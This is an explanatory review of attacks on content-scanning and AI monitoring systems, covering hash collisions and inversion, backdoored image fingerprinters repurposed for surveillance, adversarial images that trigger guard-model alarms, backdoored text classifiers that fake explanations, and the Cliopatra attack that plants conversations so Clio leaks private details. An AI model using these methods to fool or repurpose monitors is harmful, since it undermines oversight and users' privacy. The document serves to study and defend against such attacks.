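An average can hide a bad result for one kind of picture. Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters*, a critique of Apple's calculations, objects that outsiders know nothing about the main test collection, and that a general image-comparison function may not treat every kind of image alike. The later experiments on faces confirmed the second point. If only a small part of Apple's collection were close-up faces, three false matches in 100 million would be a poor guide to the error rate for an album full of baby pictures. Apple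 could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing error rates for different kinds of photo.

### What the official accuracy figures measure

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at "less than one in one trillion per year." Flagging an account takes about 30 matches, so natural collisions between single pictures don't refute that figure.

They do raise a doubt about the calculation. Multiplying the small chances of individual false matches normally assumes that the errors are independent, so that one false match doesn't make another more likely. But people take many similar photos of the same child in the same room, and Steinebach found that PhotoDNA can give photos from one series similar fingerprints. If NeuralHash did the same, a parent with one false match might well have several, and 30 would be less improbable than Apple's figure implies. Apple built in a large safety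 margin, but the error rates it published were for single images, not whole photo libraries.

The best-known figure for PhotoDNA is a false positive rate of 1 in 50 billion. The European Commission repeated it in a 2023 report and said it was based on testing, and Levy and Robinson also relied on it. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace it to *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, the 2019 testimony to the US Congress by Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft. They say the testimony doesn't explain how the number was obtained.

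The error rate reported in the testimony is identical to a target set before PhotoDNA existed. In 2008, Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up requirements for a system to detect abuse images, including that it should wrongly classify no more than one image in 50 billion. Tests may have confirmed that PhotoDNA met this target, but without a published method, outsiders can't tell whether the reported rate was measured or is the target repeated as a result.

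The strength of the claim also depends on what the 50 billion counts. If it counts comparisons between two pictures, the new experiment came close to that rate, with one false match in 20.5 billion pairs of portraits at the stricter threshold. If it counts pictures checked against a whole list, as the 2008 wording suggests, the claim is much more demanding. With 300,000 listed images and the same rate of collision, PhotoDNA would wrongly match about one portrait in 68,000. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA misses the target by many orders of magnitude. The second reading supports their conclusion for portraits, although they compared the target with collisions within a collection.

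Steinebach cites an even stronger claim, attributed to an NCMEC study, that PhotoDNA has a false positive rate below 1 in 1 trillion and misses fewer than 2% of pictures. He suspects that the first figure mixes test results with mathematical assumptions, and he considers both figures unrealistic for cropped pictures.

Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12% after appeals for 2024, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say is in line with their estimates. The match means little, because their estimates depend on how many portraits they assume are in the collection. Meta's figure does show that some mistakes remain in a working system even with human reviewers.

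### Rebuilding a picture from its fingerprint

A list of fingerprints would be safer to store and share than the pictures if nobody could work back from a fingerprint to its picture. This matters most to victims. NCMEC runs Take It Down, a service for people who want to stop the spread of sexual pictures taken of them before they were 18. The user's device computes the fingerprint, and the picture never leaves the device. The service sends the fingerprint to platforms such as Instagram and TikTok, which check for matches. In 2023 the service received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 fingerprints. It assured users that nobody could recreate a picture from a fingerprint.

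In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) tried to reconstruct approximations of pictures from their fingerprints alone, a process called hash inversion. They tested PDQ, NeuralHash, PhotoDNA and a simple function called aHash. They had confirmed that the image-removal service Take It Down used PDQ by inspecting its website. Using a graphics card released in 2015, they trained an image-generating model on 1,000 celebrity portraits and their fingerprints, then gave it the fingerprints of other portraits. Its reconstructions often had the right hair colour, hair length and face shape, and included some information about the background.

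The numerical scores are less impressive, especially for the function the victims' service used. Hawkes and colleagues computed fingerprints of the original and the reconstruction and measured how many bits agreed. When they used PDQ to score reconstructions from PDQ fingerprints, 55% of the bits agreed on average and 70% at best. Two unrelated fingerprints would agree on about half their bits by chance, though Hawkes and colleagues argue that even a score of about 50% means the model has recovered half of a picture's features. Madden and colleagues cite a finding that most pairs of different images agree on less than 70% of their bits, so even the best PDQ reconstruction scored about as well as an unrelated picture might. Other measures gave higher scores, up to 97% for PDQ and 100% for PhotoDNA, but distinguished reconstructions from originals less well.

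Madden and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about inversion. They tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash on handwritten digits, celebrity portraits and varied photographs. Their model recovered nothing meaningful from the varied photographs, even after they simplified the task by converting the pictures to black and white. It had some success with digits and portraits, but only from PhotoDNA fingerprints, and the reconstructed faces were not identifiable.

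Their explanation is that digits look much alike, and so do portraits. A model trained on portraits has already learned to put a face in the middle with hair around it, so the fingerprint only has to supply a few details. Varied photographs have no such common layout for a model to learn. Steinebach likewise asks how much of the picture in earlier reconstructions comes from the fingerprint and how much comes from the training pictures.

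The two teams also judged success differently. Hawkes and colleagues looked for identifiable features, while Madden and colleagues asked whether someone could recognise the face. Their conclusions can both be right, because a reconstruction too vague to identify a stranger might still reveal something to a blackmailer who already knows the victim. Neither team tested sexual images, and Hawkes and colleagues left whole bodies to future work. Intimate pictures might be similar enough for a model to learn their common features, as it did with portraits, but no published experiment has settled this.

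Deryck and colleagues partly answer Steinebach's question. They recovered the rough shapes of pictures by working from PhotoDNA's mathematics, so some of the information must come from the fingerprint. Struppek and colleagues had found a more limited leak in NeuralHash. They used fingerprints to guess what kind of picture each came from, without reconstructing it, and guessed correctly up to 52% of the time in some categories. A stolen list of fingerprints could therefore reveal something about the original pictures, but the experiments so far don't show that a thief could recover a recognisable image of a victim.

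Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice between August and December 2023. When they published, they had received no reply, and the assurance was still on the website. They suggest that people report a picture only if it is already online or they have serious reason to expect it soon. That advice may be too cautious for someone facing blackmail, because reporting a picture early can stop it from spreading. The risk from a blurred reconstruction is probably smaller than the risk of publication. Even so, the assurance was too strong, and people deciding whether to use the service deserved a more accurate one.

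Longer fingerprints could reduce natural collisions, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel warn that they would also carry more information about the picture. Madden and colleagues recommend shorter ones for that reason. Designers therefore can't solve both collisions and leaks just by changing the length. Hawkes and colleagues propose protected matching, which would let platforms find shared fingerprints without seeing the rest.

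## Experiments that gave image scanners a second purpose

The false matches in those experiments came from chance or from outsiders. An insider could also cause false matches to make a scanner detect something other than abuse images. Critics of Apple's plan had feared this, and two research teams have tested whether it is technically possible. One team built a fingerprinting model that also recognised chosen faces. The other added entries to a fingerprint list so that a scanner would report photos of chosen places.

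### A copy detector that recognises one face

In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) imagined an attack by a government that requires messaging services to scan pictures on users' phones and supplies the fingerprinting software. The government also sets the matching threshold, can add a few pictures to the list of images to match, and sees whatever the scanner flags. It wants to find new photos of one person.

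The researchers started from a design that had won a Facebook competition for detecting copied images. They trained ten ordinary models and ten with a hidden second purpose. Each of the second ten targeted a different person from a public photo collection.

| Median result | Ordinary models | Models with a hidden purpose |
|---|---|---|
| New photos of the target flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| Photos of other people flagged as the target | 5.7 per million | 82.7 per million |
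| Copied images detected | 49.5% | 49.3% |

The hidden purpose had almost no effect on the models' official task, but its face matching was less precise than ordinary face recognition needs to be. At a rate of 82.7 false matches per million, a government that searched a billion photos of people would collect about 83,000 pictures of strangers. It would then have to sort these, perhaps with conventional face-recognition software.

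The model can't report anyone until the list contains a fingerprint that represents the target. The researchers had to add only one picture to achieve this. To make a picture that a curator would accept, they slightly altered an unrelated one until it had the right fingerprint. They used photos of dogs in place of illegal images, and the altered versions scored 0.98 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. The experiment supports an earlier warning by Abelson and colleagues that someone could disguise a list entry this way.

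A single model could also search for ten people at once, although it then flagged only 51.3% of their new photos. Training on 25 photos of the target instead of 100 lowered the rate more, to 34.7%. A stricter matching threshold gave little protection. At the strictest setting tested, the models detected only about 32% of copied images but still flagged 65.5% of the target's photos.

### What an inspector would notice

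An inspector who ran the usual tests would find a normal copy detector, and counting false matches wouldn't reveal the second purpose. When Jain and colleagues checked 1.4 million ordinary pictures against a list of a million entries, the unaltered models wrongly flagged 2,873 pictures per million and the altered models 2,774.

Testing the model on faces might not reveal its second purpose. It didn't flag faces in general, and it recognised only 0.5% of new photos of people other than its target. The researchers also compared activity inside the model for pictures with and without faces and noticed no difference. But they had built the model themselves and made the comparison by eye, and no independent auditor in the study tried to detect the second purpose.

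Jain and colleagues don't claim that the second purpose is undetectable. An inspector with photos of the right person would quickly see that the scanner flags that person's photos far too often, but the inspector has to know whom to test. An inspector could try a few hundred prominent journalists and opposition politicians, but not everyone a government might want to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) goes further, proving that for some kinds of model, a malicious trainer can hide behaviour that no practical inspection would find, even with full access to the model and its training data.

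### Watching a place through visitors' photos

The other team, Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022), tampered only with the list, not the fingerprinting model. In *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, they asked whether a government could monitor a place through the photos visitors take there. Their attacker collects pictures of the place in advance, works out a set of fingerprints that covers many views of it, and gets them onto the list disguised as fingerprints of illegal images. When a visitor's photo matches one, the scanner passes the photo to the attacker.

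The researchers measured success with a "surveillance rate", the share of users' photos of the target place that the scanner flags. At a rate of 40%, the attacker receives 40 of every 100 photos that users take there. A camera would provide much more, because the attacker sees nothing when nobody is taking pictures.

Researchers tested four tourist sites, including Stonehenge and the Leaning Tower of Pisa, using photos from Instagram. They also filmed two rooms, with one of them playing the attacker and another the visitor. After they added 5,000 fingerprints to a list of 100,000, or 5%, NeuralHash flagged an average of 45% of photos across the six places and PDQ flagged 36%. NeuralHash's rate ranged from 23% at the pyramids of Giza to 85% in one of the rooms.

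The peer-reviewed version, *Experimental Analyses of the Physical Surveillance Risks in Client-Side Content Scanning* (Hooda, Labunets and colleagues, 2024), used far fewer entries, adding 1,000 fingerprints to a list of 500,000 (0.2%). It replaced NeuralHash with another machine-learned function, which flagged 36.2% of photos on average, compared with 23.7% for PDQ. The number of entries matters more than their share of the list, because attackers have to get about 1,000 disguised images past a curator for each place they want to monitor.

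The company might not notice the extra matches. On a separate collection of more than 10 million photos of other scenes, the added entries raised the false match rate from 0.412% to 0.474% for the learned function and from 0.218% to 0.267% for PDQ. Hooda and colleagues call this effect minimal, and it is small compared with the surveillance rates. But it is a relative rise of 15% to 22%, which a company that tracked its false matches closely might spot.

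Changes at the scene also weakened the attack. In the 2022 experiments, the rate fell from 57% under matching conditions to 36% when the lighting changed and 32% when someone moved the furniture. People in the picture weakened it even more. With NeuralHash, the rate fell from 65% to 22% once a person filled a quarter of the frame, and to zero when they filled more than 35% of it. The attack therefore works worst on close-up portraits, which would be the most useful for identifying an informant, though someone standing in the background could still be recognisable.

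### Why better detection makes surveillance easier

A strict matching threshold lets offenders evade the scanner by cropping or recolouring a picture. A looser threshold catches more of these altered copies but also lets each planted fingerprint match more views of the target place.

Hooda and colleagues measured the trade-off between detecting altered copies and preventing surveillance in two rooms. As they loosened the threshold, surveillance generally rose faster than detection. They then estimated how much detection a designer would lose with a threshold strict enough to prevent surveillance.

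| Scanner and threshold | Lightly altered copies caught | Moderately altered | Heavily altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, normal | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| NeuralHash, strict | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| PDQ, normal | 80% | 30% | 15% |
| PDQ, strict | 35% | 15% | 5% |

Preventing surveillance in this way would make a NeuralHash scanner almost useless against anyone who edits a picture. The 2024 paper draws the same conclusion, but only for "most settings".

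However, the "normal" thresholds were loose. They produced false matches for about 1% of harmless pictures in the 2022 tests and 0.2% in the 2024 tests, far more than in Apple's own test of NeuralHash. A service that scanned a billion harmless photos a day at the 0.2% rate would flag two million of them. A real scanner would probably need a stricter threshold, which would make this kind of surveillance harder. The hidden face recogniser is more worrying in this respect because it kept working when Jain and colleagues tightened the threshold.

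Besides setting the threshold, a designer could add a second program, as Hooda and colleagues suggest, to check whether a flagged picture resembles illegal material at all. This program should reject an ordinary photo of a hotel room without making the scanner worse at finding altered copies, though an attacker might learn to fool it too.

### Who would need access

To tamper with the model, an attacker must control its training or the updates that reach people's phones. The company could do this, as could an outside supplier or a government that dictates which software the company uses. In Jain and colleagues' design, the attacker also needs one entry on the list for each target.

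Someone could tamper with the fingerprint list without access to the model's training. A police agency that submits confiscated images could include disguised ones, and so could anyone whose reports the curator accepts. A government could instead order the curator to add fingerprints directly. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) identifies such tampering as a weakness of fingerprint databases and notes that attackers could also delete entries.

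Either attacker must also obtain the flagged pictures, through a legal order or an insider at the company, because human review would otherwise expose the scheme.

Hooda and colleagues think the list is a more attractive target than the model. Researchers can inspect a model that runs on every phone, and a routine update might erase its second purpose, whereas the list is secret and its entries tend to stay there. This argument is more persuasive about updates than about inspection, because Jain and colleagues' results suggest that researchers could examine a public model for a long time without finding the second purpose, unless they happened to test the right face.

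Cryptographic methods can let users verify who approved the list, but Hooda and colleagues describe spotting the disguised pictures in it as an unsolved problem.

Apple's two-government rule and its threshold of about 30 matches would have made both attacks harder. Neither study included a match threshold. Apple's would protect a tourist who took three photos of a room, but not necessarily the target of a face search. At a recognition rate of 67%, someone with 45 photos of the target on their phone could expect about 30 matches.

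Both studies were laboratory experiments that used harmless stand-ins for illegal images, and neither shows that anyone has carried out such an attack. Both assume an adversary with unusual power over several parts of the system. Hooda and colleagues explicitly decline to rule out scanning on phones. The experiments show that a scanner's good performance at its official task is poor evidence that it has no other. The historical record is a better guide to how often governments or companies try to add a second task.

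### What this suggests about AI classifiers

Neither team tested a chatbot monitor, so applying their findings to one is an inference. In such a monitor, the closest equivalent to the list is whatever defines what the classifier should flag.

Developers train older classifiers on thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that these classifiers must infer the policy from the labels, so they have to be retrained whenever the policy changes. Newer classifiers read a written policy alongside each message. OpenAI uses one internally and can change its policies faster than it could by retraining. The public version can also sort content for purposes unrelated to safety, and OpenAI gives the example of a gaming forum looking for posts about cheating.

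This flexibility helps a company respond to new kinds of misuse, but it also makes a monitor much easier to repurpose than the scanners in the image experiments. Hooda and colleagues needed about 1,000 fingerprints to watch one room, whereas adding a sentence to a policy might be enough to flag a political topic however people worded it.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier that anyone can download, already has a category like that. It puts "politically sensitive content" in the same group as fraud and disinformation. This choice is public, so outsiders can question it. If a company with a private policy added the same category, users might notice the chatbot refusing their questions, but not the monitor silently flagging their accounts.

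An auditor can easily inspect a written policy if the company shares it and can show that it is the one in use, but hidden behaviour in a trained classifier is harder to find. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) planted secret triggers in text classifiers, including some that detect toxic comments. The classifiers sorted ordinary text correctly 84% to 97% of the time, but put at least 98.7% of texts containing a trigger into the category the attacker had chosen.

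Liu and Zou then asked each classifier to explain its answers and checked whether the explanations drew on the text. In 37 of 40 tests, fewer than 2% of the triggered texts got past this check with the attacker's label. The check was much less effective when the attacker had also trained the classifier to give plausible explanations. A more elaborate audit still let through 46% to 63% of the attacks, and it wrongly flagged about one ordinary text in ten.

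Hidden triggers matter most when a company uses a guard model that someone else trained. A company that wants to repurpose its own monitor, or that receives a government order to do so, doesn't need a hidden trigger because it already controls the classifier and the policy and can read the conversations that the monitor flags.

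## Experiments on false alarms and leaked conversations in AI monitors

A company can repurpose its own monitor by changing the policy. Outsiders can't change the policy, but the monitor must process whatever users send. Some researchers have exploited this to make guard models reject harmless requests, and others to make an insights system reveal what one person had told a chatbot.

### Harmless pictures that trigger alarms

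Shi and colleagues triggered false alarms with faintly altered pictures meant for strangers to upload. In their scenario, someone who wants to make a rival's image-editing service look unreliable posts altered pictures of landscapes, pets and household objects online. When a user uploads one to the service and asks it to remove the background, the guard model flags a violent crime.

An attacker can't know what users will ask, so the researchers tested the altered pictures with realistic requests that they hadn't used to make the alterations. They reported a success rate of 78% to 84%. For individual guard models and picture collections, the rate ranged from 76% to 86% with the larger of two levels of alteration and from 70% to 81% with the smaller. The same models flagged almost none of the unaltered pictures, but the researchers had screened the pictures and requests to ensure this.

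They could also choose which offence the guard model reported. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled harmless pictures as violent crimes in 81% of trials aimed at that category, and as sex-related crimes in 80%. Such a label on someone's account could do more damage than a refused request. Shi and colleagues suggest that a service might escalate its enforcement after such alarms, but they measured only the guard models' verdicts. A reviewer who opened the file would presumably dismiss the alarm, so the danger is greater where software counts flags without human review. Forced image collisions can incriminate people in a similar way, but this attack doesn't depend on a list of forbidden pictures.

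The attacker needs the guard model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Pictures made for one guard model fooled the other three in less than 4% of trials, which the researchers attribute to differences in their image-processing components. A company that retrains a public model but keeps its image component may therefore remain exposed, although the study didn't test that case. Routine image processing helped only a little. Against one model, compressing the pictures cut the attack's success rate from 78% to 71%, and smoothing them cut it to 61%.

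Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) had already found the same weakness in text. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, they report that seemingly harmless strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of users' requests. They too needed the model's weights for this result. Their attacker also had to insert the string into the victim's requests, for example through a software flaw or phishing, and someone with that access could do more harm than causing refusals. Shi and colleagues' attacker doesn't need this access because users upload the altered pictures themselves.

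### How Clio summarises conversations

Guard models judge one request at a time, whereas Clio, Anthropic's insights system, looks for patterns across many conversations. Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

Suppose a man asks Claude whether his cough could be connected to the lung disease he had years ago. If his chat is in the sample, a small language model reads it and answers a preset question, such as what the user wanted, in a sentence or two. The model is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Anthropic calls each answer a facet. Ordinary software extracts simpler features, such as the number of messages.

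Software then converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers. It might group the man's question with others about breathing problems. If a group contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts, Clio drops it.

A larger language model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to omit private information. A language model then grades each description for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5, and Clio removes descriptions that could identify a person or a small organisation. Analysts see the rest, arranged by topic. In 2024 Anthropic estimated the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at about $49.

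That is the research version of Clio. To look for misuse, Anthropic runs a version without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and the results can be linked to individual accounts so that investigators can find the people responsible. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a help page, also discloses the link to accounts. The misuse version lacks two of Clio's four layers of privacy protection, so users depend more heavily on Anthropic's limits on which staff can see the results.

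Besides the search-engine spammers, this version found automated accounts all running the same sexual role-play and others reselling access to Claude. Anthropic also used it to look for unexpected problems after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as producing campaign material, which its rules forbid. Authorised staff review suspicious groups, and the company said it took no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone. Clio finds only patterns that many conversations share, so it is poor at catching a lone offender.

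Anthropic also used Clio to check its other monitors. It asked a Claude model to rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with how often its safety classifiers had flagged that group. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be perfect agreement). The disagreements revealed both false alarms and misses. The classifiers were flagging harmless programming questions that touched on security, but they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group devoted to unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Because the ratings also came from a language model, this method would miss any error that the model and the classifiers shared.

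### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages to test whether Clio could recover their topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Anthropic attributes the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also lowered the quality of the test chats. The lower figure is still more relevant to a misuse monitor.

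Two years later, Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warned that Clio's accuracy tests covered only the topics of conversations, not judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. It adds that the group descriptions tend to make conversations sound worse than they are, so legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice". One cause is that Clio's instructions encourage the model to describe harm plainly. An investigator who opens a group because of its alarming title may therefore find mostly ordinary conversations.

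The privacy results looked better. Anthropic's automated checker found private information in about 10% of a sample of 5,000 real chats, in 1.5% of the first summaries, and in none of the group descriptions Clio then wrote. Anthropic also tested the checker on 1,237 descriptions, about half of them with invented private details inserted, and it was right 98% of the time.

All of these tests measured accidental leaks. Anthropic warned that private details might slip through several stages, but the privacy consultant Ted pointed out in *Research highlight* that the company's discussion of privacy risks did not consider that someone might feed Clio conversations designed to cause a leak.

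### What *Cliopatra* extracted

*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested that possibility on a copy of Clio that the researchers built from its published design. They did not attack Anthropic's system or any real user. The copy analysed 1,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, together with invented medical chats. Each of the 100 targets was a fictional patient whose chat mentioned an age, a gender, some symptoms and a past disease.

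The attacker wanted to learn a patient's disease. They already knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, as a colleague or a friend of a friend might, and had a list of the 47 possible diseases. They also knew the smallest group Clio would accept and could experiment with the same language models that Clio used. The attacker planted conversations among the others, and these caused Clio to reveal the patient's disease in a group description.

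Annamalai and colleagues measured success for two kinds of attacker. The cautious attacker named a disease only when a description clearly matched the patient. The bolder one used a language model to study all the descriptions and guessed every time.

| Models running the copy | Cautious attacker: patients for whom they named a disease | Cautious attacker: answers that were correct | Bolder attacker: patients guessed correctly |
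|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% | 81% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% | 44% |
| Llama | 20% | 100% | 42% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% | 39% |

Someone who knew the same facts but never saw Clio's output would have guessed right for 22% of patients.

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude, so Claude's much lower figure of 17% is the better guide to Anthropic's own system. The attacker's precision is more troubling than its success rate, because a blackmailer who can tell when they have succeeded doesn't need to succeed often. Across all four model families, the cautious attacker named about 120 diseases and got one wrong.

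Much of the leakage began at the first stage, when Claude summarised the patients' chats. The disease remained in 49% of the summaries, even though Claude was instructed to remove identifying information. It is debatable whether this counts as a failure, because the instructions mention names, locations and phone numbers but not illnesses, and a summary that left out every illness would be useless to anyone studying how people ask about their health. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic had promised privacy in a much broader sense. Anthropic's 2026 threat model supports them, because it lists inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition as a privacy harm.

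In tests where the attacker knew five symptoms, Clio produced 163 descriptions that gave away a patient's disease. The automated privacy check passed all of them and gave more than half the top mark for privacy. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the check in every case made no difference.

The kinds of detail the checker was grading help reconcile this result with its 98% accuracy. Anthropic's test examples included names, addresses and financial details. The leaked descriptions contained an age, a gender and an illness, which the checker's explanations called common or generic. They are generic to a stranger, but someone who already knows that a 47-year-old colleague has been short of breath may be able to identify that colleague from them. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in the testing of tools that remove personal details from text, including one from Anthropic.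 Evaluators have traditionally checked whether such tools delete specific identifiers, which leaves it unclear whether someone could still work out who the text is about.

Because a human reviewer might be more suspicious than the checker, Annamalai and colleagues also tried a version of the attack that produced innocuous-looking descriptions. With Claude, this version worked for 25% of patients, compared with 26% for the obvious version, and only about 15% of the descriptions mentioned age, gender or symptoms. The researchers expect such descriptions to get past people too, but they measured only what the descriptions contained and did not test how reviewers would react.

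They also extracted secret software keys, which work like passwords, from 56% of 100 artificial coding chats. Those chats asked for the key to appear unchanged, so this figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary coding chats would leak keys.

The attack became much less effective as the number of chats grew. With Claude and five known symptoms, it exposed 26% of patients among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The last figure is two patients out of 100, so it is very rough. Annamalai and colleagues argue that exposing even a handful of patients with certainty is a serious breach, since a privacy promise has to hold for everyone. That is a fair standard for a system advertised as preserving privacy. But the trend also suggests that Clio is most dangerous when run on a small set of conversations, and someone looking for a particular kind of misuse would naturally narrow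 the data.

### Whether it would work on the real system

How much this matters depends on who sees Clio's output. Ted, who praised the attack, also suggested that Anthropic might not need stronger protection in practice, since it wasn't sharing the data publicly and analysed only a sample of conversations. The first reason no longer holds. In 2026 Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The researchers never saw the conversations, but in August Anthropic published the resulting group descriptions and statistics. It hopes to expand the programme.

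Anthropic's staff read every group description before sharing it. In each study, they altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the descriptions because the system's summaries of misuse explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

To test the release, Anthropic also gave the descriptions to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which looks for privacy weaknesses from an attacker's point of view, along with its threat model and $1,000 in Claude credits. In two weeks, the lab couldn't identify any users, but it did link one group to a popular open-source project because the description echoed distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic didn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies.

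This is good evidence that the published descriptions don't accidentally reveal people's identities. However, Northeastern University (2026) reported that Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, used an off-the-shelf language model to identify some of the participants in a different Anthropic release, a set of 1,250 supposedly anonymous interviews. Individual interviews contain far more clues to a person's identity than a two-sentence description of a whole group.

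The audit doesn't refute *Cliopatra*, however. The auditors tried to work backwards from finished descriptions, whereas Annamalai and colleagues assume an attacker who has already influenced what the descriptions contain. If nobody had planted conversations in the three studies, even a perfect audit would have found no trace of the attack.

Anthropic answers that objection by argument rather than experiment. In its threat model, the company considers an outsider who plants conversations. It calls this attack possible, but "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic publishes the dates a study covers only afterwards, so the attacker wouldn't know when to act or what the researchers were studying. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling from a very large volume of traffic, form a large enough group and get past both automated and human review.

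Sampling is the most convincing of these obstacles. *Cliopatra* always included the patient's chat in the data. If a real study drew 250,000 conversations from, say, 250 million, any particular chat would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included, whatever the attacker did. An attacker looking for one person's secret would almost always fail. The automated review is much weaker protection, because the checker failed to catch any of the 163 leaks.

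Annamalai and colleagues accept that sampling would lower the average success rate, but they argue that the attacker can stay silent after a failure and be confident after a success. They also consider a case in which an outsider plants the conversations and a curious employee reads the output. Anthropic's threat model explicitly excludes its own internal use of the system, so it does not cover this case.

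An experiment could settle most of the dispute. Anthropic could let an outside team plant conversations about fictional patients in the live system, so that no real secrets were at risk. The team wouldn't know the test period in advance, and Anthropic would run its normal sampling and review without warning the reviewers. If the team recovered nothing after many attempts at realistic sizes, Anthropic's confidence would be justified. If it recovered a few correct diagnoses, that would show that the obstacles make the attack rarer but don't prevent it. Publishing the minimum group sizes and the fraction of traffic sampled would also let outsiders estimate the odds.

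### When users' text influences the monitor

A monitor built on a language model reads text written by the people it watches, and that text can influence what the monitor does. The model can recognise the same scam in many different wordings, but it has no firm boundary between material it should describe and instructions it should follow. Fingerprint matching is easier to reason about because the software only compares numbers, although people can fool that too.

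This also weakens the case for relying on several layers of protection. Anthropic described Clio's layers as defence in depth, meaning that one should catch what another misses. That works best when the layers fail for different reasons. Three of Clio's four layers are language models following written instructions, so the same planted text may get past more than one of them. Anthropic acknowledged in the 2024 paper that failures might be correlated across stages, and *Cliopatra* shows how someone could cause such correlated failures.

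Investigators using the version of Clio that looks for misuse can already trace accounts, so manipulation is a more relevant worry than leaking identities to them. Anthropic recognises that someone might plant conversations to make a topic look bigger than it is, and treats this as a threat to research integrity. In a misuse investigation, the same tactic might waste reviewers' time or make innocent users look like part of a coordinated campaign. This risk is an inference, since *Cliopatra* didn't test the misuse version. Anthropic's rule that staff investigate before acting should limit the damage.

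Annamalai and colleagues argue that similar systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google are vulnerable in principle, but they haven't attacked those systems. They did attack URANIA, a Google design that Kairouz helped develop. URANIA adds calculated randomness to protect individuals, and it resisted the attack better than Clio's privacy check did.

OpenAI's research system limits the problem more simply. Its classifiers sort each chat into fixed categories instead of writing free descriptions, and the company publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues concede that this makes extracting open-ended details unlikely, though they think rare combinations of categories could still expose someone. The restriction is a drawback for a misuse monitor because fixed categories can count the kinds of abuse a company already knows about, whereas Anthropic built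 Clio largely to find kinds it hadn't thought of.

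## Case reports on the harmful data and models behind monitors

A classifier, and the descriptions and examples that developers use to build it, might help a criminal who got hold of them. A few documented cases show that the seriousness of this risk depends on the subject.

### A toxicity predictor run in reverse

The best-known case comes from drug discovery. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used one model to invent molecules and another to predict their toxicity, so it could discard the toxic ones. In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how its technology could be misused. Fabio Urbina and colleagues prepared for the talk by making the system favour predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. They described the result in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered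 drug discovery* (2022).

In less than six hours, the system produced about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. They recognised some as known chemical warfare agents that weren't in the training data. The predictor rated some of the new molecules as even more toxic. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules.

A toxicity predictor has to encode what makes a molecule poisonous, and someone looking for a poison can use that information too. Other detectors have a similar weakness. Image fingerprints can reveal something about the pictures they came from, and some companies that screen DNA orders encrypt their lists of dangerous sequences.

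The practical danger was smaller than the number of molecules suggests. Urbina and colleagues hadn't tested the toxicity predictions or checked whether anyone could make the molecules. In 2025 the US National Academies' report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* found that AI tools could already help design toxins, but that physically producing a biological agent remained a bottleneck. The report covered biology rather than chemistry, and the tools have improved since.

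Text classifiers are also harder than toxicity predictors to turn into a source of dangerous knowledge, because they estimate whether a passage resembles forbidden material rather than estimating a physical property. Someone who used a text classifier to guide a text generator might get passages that look dangerous but contain incorrect chemistry. The examples used to train the classifier are a more obvious hazard.

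### Writing weapons examples to order

Anthropic generates most of the harmful examples it needs to train its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids content on acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes questions covering both kinds of content, along with harmless and harmful answers. An ordinary model would refuse to write many of these, so Anthropic uses one it trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. Software translates and rephrases the examples to add variety, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results.

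The method protects users' privacy. Anthropic also needed ordinary harmless text, which it collected from contractors rather than from customers' chats. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for anyone to attempt the misuse.

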